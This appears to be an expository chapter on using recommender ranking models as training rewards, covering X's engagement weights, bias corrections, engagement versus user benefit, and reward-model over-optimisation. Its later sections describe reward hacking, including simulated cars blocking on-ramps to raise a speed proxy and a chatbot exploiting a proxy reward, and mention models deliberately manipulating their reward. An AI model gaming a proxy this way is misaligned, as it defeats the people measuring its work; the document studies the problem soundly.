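When a ranking model has several outputs, its final score also depends on a decision about how much each response should count. X is the best-documented case, although it has not always published its weights. In 2023, the company published its formula separately from the code, as Arvind Narayanan noted for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, report that a reply then had 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author interacted with the reply. They also examined the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, and found that it showed how the predictions were combined but omitted the weights.

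X published working weights again in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026) lists the main positive ones in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. The figures below for viewing time and reports come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The figure for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running record of code changes kept by one user, Mick.

| Predicted response | Weight, August 2026 |
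|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies, quotes, or shares by direct message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, X's weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not counts of what others have done, so the many readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were wrong. If the model gives this viewer a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the score falls by 0.0234, which a rise of 4.7 percentage points in the chance of a like would offset. Some weights are large partly because rare actions would otherwise barely affect the score, so a weight is not simply X's opinion of an action's worth.

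Large weights on rare actions also magnify errors. Overestimating the chance of a copied link by 0.1 percentage points raises the score by 0.02, as much as overestimating the chance of a like by four percentage points. The log also has the fewest positive examples of rare actions, so a generator that looks for high scores could find many of them where the ranking model's predictions are noisiest.

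The weights change over time, and only their ratios affect the order of posts. In Mick's record, the penalty for "not interested" had grown to −55.72 by December 2026. It grew relative to a copied link, whose weight was still 20, but fell from about 86 to 79 times the weight of a like, which had risen to 0.708. A generator trained in August on a frozen copy of this score would have continued to reflect August's weights.

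Some of these choices are open to dispute. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the absence of passive signals such as lingering over a post, arguing that rewarding them promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The 2026 formula gives credit for every second spent on a post. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to its description of the label, the ranking ignores predicted replies to these posts, though Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on. Those predictions may be accurate, but X has decided that the replies aren't worth having, and it could not have derived that decision from click data.

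### Why accuracy on the log does not settle the matter

Engineers judge ranking models mainly by two tests on held-out data. Calibration compares predicted rates with actual ones. Of the showings the model gave a 5% chance of a click, about 5% should have been clicked. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures ordering. It is the chance that a random showing with a click scored higher than a random showing without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AlgoMaster recommends computing both on the next day's showings.

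A model that fails these tests is a bad reward, but one that passes can still have every fault described so far, because the next day's showings come from the same recommender, which chooses what to show in the same way. The tent model that predicts 12% for everybody is perfectly calibrated on the log, because the log contains only searchers, and the coffee prediction of 0.60 is also correct.

AUC can even be higher for the worse model. If the two items in the position example are each shown 1,000 times, the worse item gets 40 clicks and the better one gets 20. The naive model, which predicts 0.04 and 0.02, has an AUC of 0.59. A model that scores the items by their true appeal ranks them in the opposite order and has an AUC of 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

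A model can also have a high AUC by predicting how often each user clicks, without distinguishing between items. Suppose one user clicks on 20% of everything and another on 1%, and the log has 1,000 showings for each. A model that gives each user's average rate to every item has an AUC of 0.75. It would be useless as a reward because all rollouts for a given user would get the same score, leaving GRPO with no training signal. Computing the AUC separately for each user reveals this fault, but not the others.

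A more powerful model is unlikely to help much. Narayanan observes that two recommenders generally behave more alike when they share training data but not an algorithm than when they share an algorithm but not training data. A larger network fits the log better, including the patterns left by the old system's choices.

### Corrections and how far they reach

Inverse propensity weighting is the standard remedy for exposure bias. The propensity π is the probability that the old system would show this item to this user, and training counts each logged showing 1/π times, so that rare kinds of showing stand in for the many similar ones that never happened. Go back to the tent, and suppose this time that the recommender showed it to 90% of the 100 searchers and 10% of the 900 others. Each group then has 90 showings, with about 10.8 clicks from the searchers and 0.9 from the rest. The raw click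 rate is 6.5%. Weighting gives

10.8 / 0.9 + 0.9 / 0.1 = 12 + 9 = 21 clicks per 1,000 people

which is the correct 2.1%.

This works only if every user had some chance of seeing the item. In the original example the non-searchers had none, so there are no responses from them to weight. Many recommenders come close to that case, because they always show the highest-scoring items and give the rest a probability of zero. The propensities must also be right. A platform that randomises its choices can record the propensities as it goes. One that has to estimate them afterwards needs data on everything that influenced both whether the item was shown and how the user responded, so a missing record of searches would bias the tent estimate. Small propensities also make the estimate unstable, because at π = 0.001 one accidental click counts as a thousand. Engineers usually cap the weights, which makes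 the estimate more stable but reintroduces some of the bias.

Dividing clicks by the chance of examination corrects for position in the same way. In the example, 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05 and 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.10, which puts the better item ahead. A simpler method gives the model the position as an input during training, then sets that input to the same value for every item when scoring new ones. This works only if similar items appeared in different positions for reasons unrelated to their appeal. If the old system always put its best items first, the model cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of appeal. Neither method corrects for items that were never shown.

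Randomised traffic needs the fewest assumptions. The platform swaps positions or inserts random items for a small share of requests, so the old system's choices don't bias the resulting data. Users see some poor recommendations as a result, and there is little data per item. If a service sets aside a million random showings for a catalogue of ten million items, the average item gets a tenth of a showing. In practice a platform would randomise among items that have already passed retrieval, so the data cover only those items, not everything a generator might propose. X's feed has a milder form of exploration, which lifts one little-seen post to around 15th or 16th place. According to Mick, early likes help decide which post gets the slot, so the responses are not a random sample.

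All these methods improve the estimate of E[Y(1)], the response to a recommendation, but do not measure E[Y(0)], the response without one. To estimate the effect, a platform has to withhold an item at random from some of the users who would have received it and compare the two groups. It can do this for purchases because it records them however the shopper found the product. But the experiment can require many shoppers. For the grinder, just over 100 in each group would put the expected difference two standard errors from zero. The coffee has a smaller effect and a much noisier baseline, so it would need about 4,800 in each group, and that is for only one product and one type of shopper. Pooling many products makes the experiment feasible but gives an average effect, while a reward needs an estimate for each item and user.

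X's released code includes a mechanism for such a test. It assigns each post-viewer pair to one of 100 fixed buckets, and a setting determines what percentage of pairs the feed withholds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that this setting defaults to zero.

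## How closely does engagement track benefit to the user?

Even if a platform removed every distortion from its logs and could predict exactly what each user would do with and without each recommendation, its reward would measure only how much engagement a recommendation causes. The platform couldn't learn whether that engagement benefits the user by improving its predictions.

### What counts as benefit

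User benefit, as defined earlier, depends on the user's own considered judgement. Other standards can give different answers. Someone might stay up until one in the morning watching comedy clips, laugh throughout, and wish the next day that they had gone to bed. Revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose, would count the clips as good for this person because they kept watching. A standard based on feelings in the moment would too, but by the person's considered judgement the clips were bad for them. If someone reads a distressing report about a war and is glad to have read it, the recommendation was good by their considered judgement but bad by their feelings in the moment.

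Economists often measure benefit by consumer surplus, the most a person would pay for something minus what they do pay. This gives a dollar figure, but it may depend on whether the person is asked at midnight or the next morning. One can also judge a feed by its effects on other people, such as whether it makes readers more hostile to their political opponents. One cannot choose between these standards from data alone. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat the choice as a normative question that the designer has to answer before measuring anything.

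Few people form a considered judgement about a single video, and a recommendation can change that judgement, especially if it comes with persuasive text. As a measure of benefit, though, considered judgement fits the most common complaint about engagement, which is that people end up doing what they would rather not have done.

### The case for engagement

Someone who chooses to spend a free evening on a television series probably likes it. A person also gives up an hour to watch a documentary, but nothing to tell a survey that they want more documentaries. Logs cover nearly everyone who uses the platform, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), though otherwise critical of engagement, acknowledges that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data.

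Retention also offers some protection, because people tend to leave a service that keeps disappointing them. A platform that tests whether users come back should therefore notice its worst mistakes. On this reasoning, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, predicted that Twitter's engagement-based feed would leave readers happier and less angry than a chronological one. They found that it left readers happier but also angrier.

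Better recommendations can also raise engagement by helping people find what suits them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, uses a model of viewing in which each user has a best title, and a recommender that fails to find it recommends a popular one instead. Recommending a title adds a bonus to its appeal. Suppose that, relative to doing something else, the appeal of a user's best title is −0.2, the appeal of the popular title is −0.6, and the bonus is 0.5. If the service recommends the popular title, that title's appeal rises to −0.1 and the user watches nothing. If it recommends the best title, that title's appeal rises to +0.3 and the user watches it.

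This user is better off if the bonus represents the search effort that the recommendation saved. If it only reflects the pull of a prominent position, the user has spent the evening on something worth −0.2. In this model, better matching increases viewing only in cases like this one, where the user would not have watched even their best title without a recommendation. Better matching also moves people from a popular title to one they like more, which helps them but doesn't change the number of viewings.

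### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether to refill it or put it out of reach. In their model, the platform wants to make users happy but can observe only how much they consume.

The user in the model has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and consumes items one after another. For the reflective self, an item is worth v on average, but consuming it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q, called the content's span. Once it no longer wants another, further items are worth nothing to it, and consuming each one still means giving up W.

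In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's impulsive self reacts faster than the reflective self. With probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, an item appeals to the impulsive self so much that the user moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self does not react.

A session therefore has a wanted part, which averages 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, which averages p/(1 − p) items. Adding them up gives

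engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

where utility is the reflective self's. That self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the utility would be negative. The table works out some cases with W = 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
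| Padded | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Somewhat moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Better, padded and very moreish (hard to stop consuming) content all double the session from five items to ten, but the user's utility rises to 11 with better content, falls to 2 with padded content and falls to zero with very moreish content. A ranking model that predicted session length perfectly would score all three equally. In the padded case, the user keeps watching because they still haven't got what they came for, not because their self-control lapses. It is like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

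Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the content that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value per item.

The model also weakens the argument from retention. If p rises beyond 5/6 in the last row, the reflective self stops opening the app and engagement drops from ten items to none. Until then, engagement rises steadily while utility falls, so the platform can't predict the drop from session lengths. The threat of quitting keeps a platform from making people worse off than they would be without it, but the platform can still leave them no better off. Real users differ, so some would leave sooner. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking the number of users as well as the length of their sessions.

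Content that grips people may also be worth more to them, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.8. Utility then peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and a session lasts 6.2 items. Engagement peaks at 14.5 items, when p is 0.90 and utility is zero. Engagement and utility therefore rise together only until p reaches 0.55. Setting p to 0 would eliminate unwanted viewing but lower utility to 5, so minimising regret would be a mistake, as would maximising engagement.

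Maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. If p never exceeds α and every v lies within β of a common value v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (items per session at the user's best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both 0.05, v₀ = 2 and best sessions of five items, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a utility of roughly 5. But the platform can't observe p, q or v.

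The model is deliberately simple. The mix of content stays the same throughout a session, and the platform looks only at session length. A real ranking model also predicts saves, shares and complaints, which may help separate good content from content that is just hard to stop consuming. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which a critic could call paternalistic. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) replies that a platform has to serve one self or the other, and that users who chose between recommenders in advance would always choose the one that serves their longer-term goals. That is persuasive if people do choose in advance, but the conclusion follows from the assumption that the reflective self makes the choice.

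Users may be able to correct the problem themselves by changing what they engage with. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who opens a music app at work to hear calm music. The app plays one track after another and earns more the longer the person listens. If the user's impulsive self listens longer to livelier music, the app has no incentive to play calm music as long as the user keeps coming back. To change that, the reflective self has to signal what the user wants by engaging less often, giving up some of the app's benefit in the meantime.

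### Harm without weak self-control

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, argue that engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit to users even if every user always picks the best option on offer. In their model, a platform shows two items at a time, and the user chooses one or neither. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a high base value, (1 − f)/f, for a small fraction f of users and −1 for the rest, so their average is zero. Random variation in taste also affects every choice.

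In an example with 100 new users, one values niche items at 99. If the platform shows everyone two popular items, about 84 people choose something, and their total utility is 186. If it shows everyone one popular and one niche item, about 76 choose something, but total utility rises to 238.

Engagement falls because the platform counts a choice as 1 however much the person likes the item. The fan would probably have chosen a popular item anyway, so delighting that person adds only about 0.16 to the expected count. The other 99 people have one fewer item they might like, and together they make nearly nine fewer choices. Besbes and colleagues prove that when niche fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items.

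In their model, the remedy is for the platform to show each new user a mixed pair and switch to popular items once the user's choices make it less likely than at the start that this person is a fan. About 91% of ordinary users pass over the niche item the first time, so the platform quickly identifies most of them. If each successive round counts 99% as much as the one before, this policy lowers engagement by only 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. If the platform considers only the current round, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%.

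The size of the gain depends largely on the assumption that each fan values a niche item more when fans are rarer, so their combined benefit never shrinks. Real tastes may be less extreme. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which tastes varied more smoothly and the platform had no access to their distribution. Engagement and utility again favoured different policies, but only when few enough people liked niche items.

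The harm also depends on what the platform can predict. If a ranking model could predict each user's choices, it would score niche items highly for the fan, who is almost certain to choose one. But suppose the fan's data in the log looks like everyone else's. If each item appeared alone, about 73% of these users would choose the popular one and 28% the niche one, so a perfectly calibrated model would score the popular item higher for all of them. GRPO would then push the generator away from the niche item even for the fan, and no one would discover that this user was a fan.

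### What users say about the feeds they get

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's feed with 806 users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

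Twitter users rated the engagement-based selection 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the chronological one, a small difference roughly equal to moving from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Overall, its tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when they had the engagement-based feed, even though users liked its political content less.

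The comparison is limited because Milli and colleagues looked at a single moment and only ten tweets from each feed, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Chronological order is also a weak baseline, since it isn't based on what a person would like.

For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds they had built: an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or one that ranked toxic posts and unusually prolific posters lower. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.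 After the election, users of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. The engagement-based feed also did not produce significantly more posting, liking or sharing. However, it was the researchers' imitation of a commercial algorithm, and a platform with more data might have increased both enjoyment and engagement.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that when young adults arranged their own news feeds, the results overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did. If engagement were only a noisy measure of what these people said they wanted, the overlap should have been greater than chance.

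### How much use is unwanted

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured the conflict between the two selves more directly. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and recorded how much they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the following day and which users mostly couldn't override on the spot. Although they weren't paid to use the limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This willingness to pay for limits on their own future choices is hard to explain if those choices always reflected what they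 wanted.

The researchers also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments. Because using the apps less made people want them less, use was still down by 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes in the three after that. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

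People may also use such limits for other reasons, such as wanting to please the experimenters. Allcott and colleagues reply that participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them most also reported more trouble with self-control when answering other questions. But the surveys included guidance on setting limits to match participants' ideal use, which probably increased the effect. The volunteers were also not typical of Americans, though reweighting the sample to match the population raised the estimate.

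Participants also varied widely around the 31% average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), which summarizes the experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% had wanted no change in their phone use. A reward for watch time would therefore track benefit well for some users and badly for others, and the log would not show which users were in each group.

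The same summary puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of the benefit from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People can therefore use a platform more than they want to and still be much better off for having it. But these figures cover whole apps, and most of the benefit might remain if posts were ranked differently. The loss estimate also comes from a 2020 experiment, run before short videos filled so much of these feeds.

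### Changing the feed and measuring well-being

Effects on general well-being are small or absent. In the addiction experiment, paying people to cut down raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD, mainly through better concentration. The time limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD, with a margin of error of about ±0.11 SD. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on well-being. This counts equally against the claims that engagement ranking makes people miserable and that the extra engagement reflects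 an improvement in their lives. But if the well-being estimate was similarly imprecise, the study could have missed a change in well-being as large as the rise in engagement.

Replacing engagement ranking can slightly worsen users' experience. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others got one of five alternatives that promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. Together, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between political camps, but an index of users' experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, and well-being did not change. The index fell most when the alternatives added news (0.068 SD) or showed posts that challenged political stereotypes (0.064 SD). Stray and colleagues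 suggest that bad news is unpleasant and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

Under the alternative rankings, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's original ranking was apparently not maximising time. The five alternatives aimed to benefit society, and a feed that aimed to serve users' own considered preferences might have had different results.

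### Are the survey answers any better?

Much of this evidence judges what people do by what they say in surveys, but survey answers have faults too. In the Twitter audit, each user answered a series of questions about some twenty tweets, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out fatigue. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) describes a problem with rating scales. Ratings only give an order, but researchers often average them as if the step from two stars to three were the same size as the step from four to five.

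What users say they want also depends on how researchers ask. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and 48% of them preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, while 29% preferred the baseline. Others specified their feed manually in a structured procedure, and 33% of them preferred the resulting feed, while 28% preferred the baseline. The two groups presumably had similar wishes, but the interview captured them better.

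Users' stated wishes are not always wiser than their choices, either. Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets in their study by whether each user wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility toward the user's own side and about as much toward the other. In the news curation study, by contrast, participants' own feeds contained a similar amount of material from across the political divide. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so civil posts from opponents may have been scarce. In any case, a person could decide on reflection that they want to hear less from their opponents, which might be bad for politics but still count as a benefit to the user.

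### A purchase kept and a minute watched

The gap between engagement and benefit also depends on what the platform offers and which response it counts. An extra minute of video may require no decision if the next clip starts automatically, whereas a purchase costs money, usually takes some thought, and can be returned. A shopper who keeps and uses a product has given much better evidence of benefit than a viewer who let the next clip play. Taobao's 1.97% rise in completed transactions is therefore better evidence of benefit than a similar rise in watch time would be, though buyers may still return or regret some of those purchases.

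Some evidence suggests that personalised rankings can benefit users substantially. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings produced considerably more consumer surplus than showing everyone the same bestseller-based order, although some people gained much more than others. However, such estimates usually infer value from people's choices, so they cannot be used to test the revealed-preference assumption that people's choices show what they value.

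Within a single app, a deliberate response is generally better evidence of benefit than a passive one. Saving a recipe on Pinterest suggests a plan to use it, while pausing over a photograph of a car crash suggests very little. But deliberate responses, such as angry replies, can also mislead. In X's published weights from August 2026, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, whether or not the person replying is glad to have seen the post.

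## Why can harder training against a proxy make results worse?

A ranking model's score can predict value well across a whole catalogue but poorly among the items it scores highest. Training pushes a generator toward those items, which can score highly either because the user would value them or because the model overrates them. This is the problem described by Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It applies whether value means true engagement or user benefit, because the score is a proxy for both.

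### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

In a simple example, the true values of the items available for one user follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ranking model scores each item at its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. A system draws n items at random and recommends the one with the highest score. This procedure, best-of-n sampling, is the simplest way to optimise against a score.

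With 16 items, the winning score averages about 2.5, but the winner's true value averages only 1.25. With 512 items, the figures are 4.3 and 2.15. The expected value follows from the score:

expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Value and error have equal variance here, so on average half of a winning score is error. A score without error would have found an item worth 1.77 among 16 and 3.04 among 512, so the errors reduce what the search gains but don't make it harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that if value and error are independent and normal, expected value always rises with the score.

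### What makes the result fall

The draw can also include items that the log barely covers. In this example, one item in 1,000 has a true value of −2, but the ranking model was trained on nothing like it and scores it 10. Whenever one of these items is in the draw, it has the highest score and is selected.

| Items drawn | Score, noise only | Value, noise only | Score, with overrated items | Value, with overrated items |
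|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 3.73 | 1.43 |
| 512 | 4.30 | 2.15 | 6.59 | 0.49 |

The chance of drawing at least one overrated item is 1.6% in a draw of 16 and 40% in a draw of 512. As the draw grows, the average score keeps rising, but the value peaks at around 70 items and then falls. With a large enough draw, the user nearly always gets an item worth −2, which is worse than a random pick. Testing the score on typical items would barely reveal the problem, because only 1 in 1,000 is overrated.

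Harder training can also stop improving results when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Very large errors are then rare but not negligible. Suppose an item's score is the sum of its true value and an error, and the score is 10. If value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, an even split (5 and 5) is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value stays normal but the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, a value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. The highest scores are then almost no evidence of high value.

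*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when independent errors have a much heavier tail than value, raising the score required for selection eventually gives no better value than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

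A predicted click rate cannot exceed 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed errors are more likely when a reward counts raw seconds of watch time or multiplies rare actions by large weights. GRPO limits the effect of any single error, because a wildly overrated item gets at most the advantage that a lone hit would get under the rule reward. But the other items in its group then get nearly the same negative advantage, however good they are.

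A third cause is that the proxy may track true reward only under the old system. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the system that produced the log. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves true reward lower than under the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars are trained to improve traffic, with average speed as the proxy. With ordinary driving, higher speeds mean shorter journeys. After training, the cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway but leaves everyone waiting to join it stuck.

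A news app could have the same problem. If its old recommender showed only articles from vetted outlets, people who read to the end might usually have learned something, so reading time would be a reasonable proxy. A generator that can propose any page may find pages that keep people reading by leaving the promised answer until the last line.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Embedded Agency* (2019) credits David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with identifying four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), with examples from recommendation.

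| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, so top scores are partly luck | A new song tops the list because its first ten listeners happened to like it |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Shoppers in the log were happier with bigger discounts, up to 40%, but most items at 95% off are counterfeits |
| Causal | Proxy and goal are correlated, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Recommended coffee sells well because of shoppers' habits, so recommending it more adds few sales |
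| Adversarial | Other people game the proxy | Creators learn that replies raise a post's score and write posts to provoke them |

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional kind is the easiest to deal with, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. In the first example above, that means halving every score. This corrects the platform's expectations but keeps the items in the same order, so the system recommends the same item. The discount changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

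The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the data come from the range where the proxy still tracks the goal. Gao and colleagues treat the adversarial kind as a future risk for chatbots, where a capable model deliberately manipulates its reward. In recommenders, people already try to manipulate the score because creators and sellers profit when their items rank highly.

### The over-optimisation curves

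Gao and colleagues measured how much a language model can be trained against a proxy reward before its results get worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, which they called the "gold" reward. Then they optimised chatbots against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold reward.

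They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, which gives 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.24 for n = 512. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, and the constants differ between the two methods. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit in a later test up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes.

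Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n:

a − 2b·d = 0, so d* = a/(2b) and R* = a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning:

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d* = e^(a/b − 1) and R* = b·d*

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, equivalent to choosing among about 148 outputs. If d* is the value of d at each method's peak, the gain falls back to zero at 2d* for best-of-n and at e·d*, or about 2.7d*, for reinforcement learning. The two methods use up KL divergence at different rates, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing them.

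Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, which b captures, because independent normal noise could not have produced it. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Larger chatbots gained less from the training than smaller ones, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The same curve suggests that it helps to retrain the reward model during training, as platforms do with ranking models. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the gain rises by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Taken literally, the formula puts the peak for four stages four times as far out and four times as high. Gao and colleagues caution that it must break down for large k. For a recommender, fresh data would help only if it included responses to what the generator now proposes.

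*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the evidence doesn't show that the logarithm is needed.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained a chatbot with 2 billion parameters using PPO, and another language model compared its answers with those of the version before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, the trained chatbot's length-adjusted win rate was only 0.1%, although the proxy reward had kept rising. Passing the reward through a function that levels off at high scores raised the win rate to 70.8%. This change helped less with GRPO, perhaps because GRPO lacks PPO's reward-predicting network, which extreme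 values could destabilise.

Gao and colleagues had found that more data helps but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one by treating outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of possible outputs relevant to a given prompt. So pM is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to one prompt. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the data can't support any further gain.

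Aouad and colleagues tested this with chatbot reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward closely followed √log M (R² = 0.992), although log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). Returns diminish quickly under either fit. With p = 1, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Results don't have to fall after the peak, according to the same theory. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the reward model scores each output at its expected value given the data, so an output the data give no information about gets an average score. Optimising harder against such a score may achieve nothing, but on average it does no harm. Reward models cause harm when they confidently give high scores to outputs they have no data on.

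### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the KL penalty as a safeguard against a noisy or misspecified reward. If β is the multiple of the KL divergence that it subtracts, the best policy has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

An item that the reference model rarely proposes therefore needs a very high score to become common, and how high depends on β. At 0.001, the value in Li and colleagues' recommender experiment, a lead of 0.01 in GRPO's rescaled scores multiplies an item's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The penalty would barely constrain a generator trained all the way to this optimum. In practice, the generator probably stays close to its starting point mostly because training stops early.

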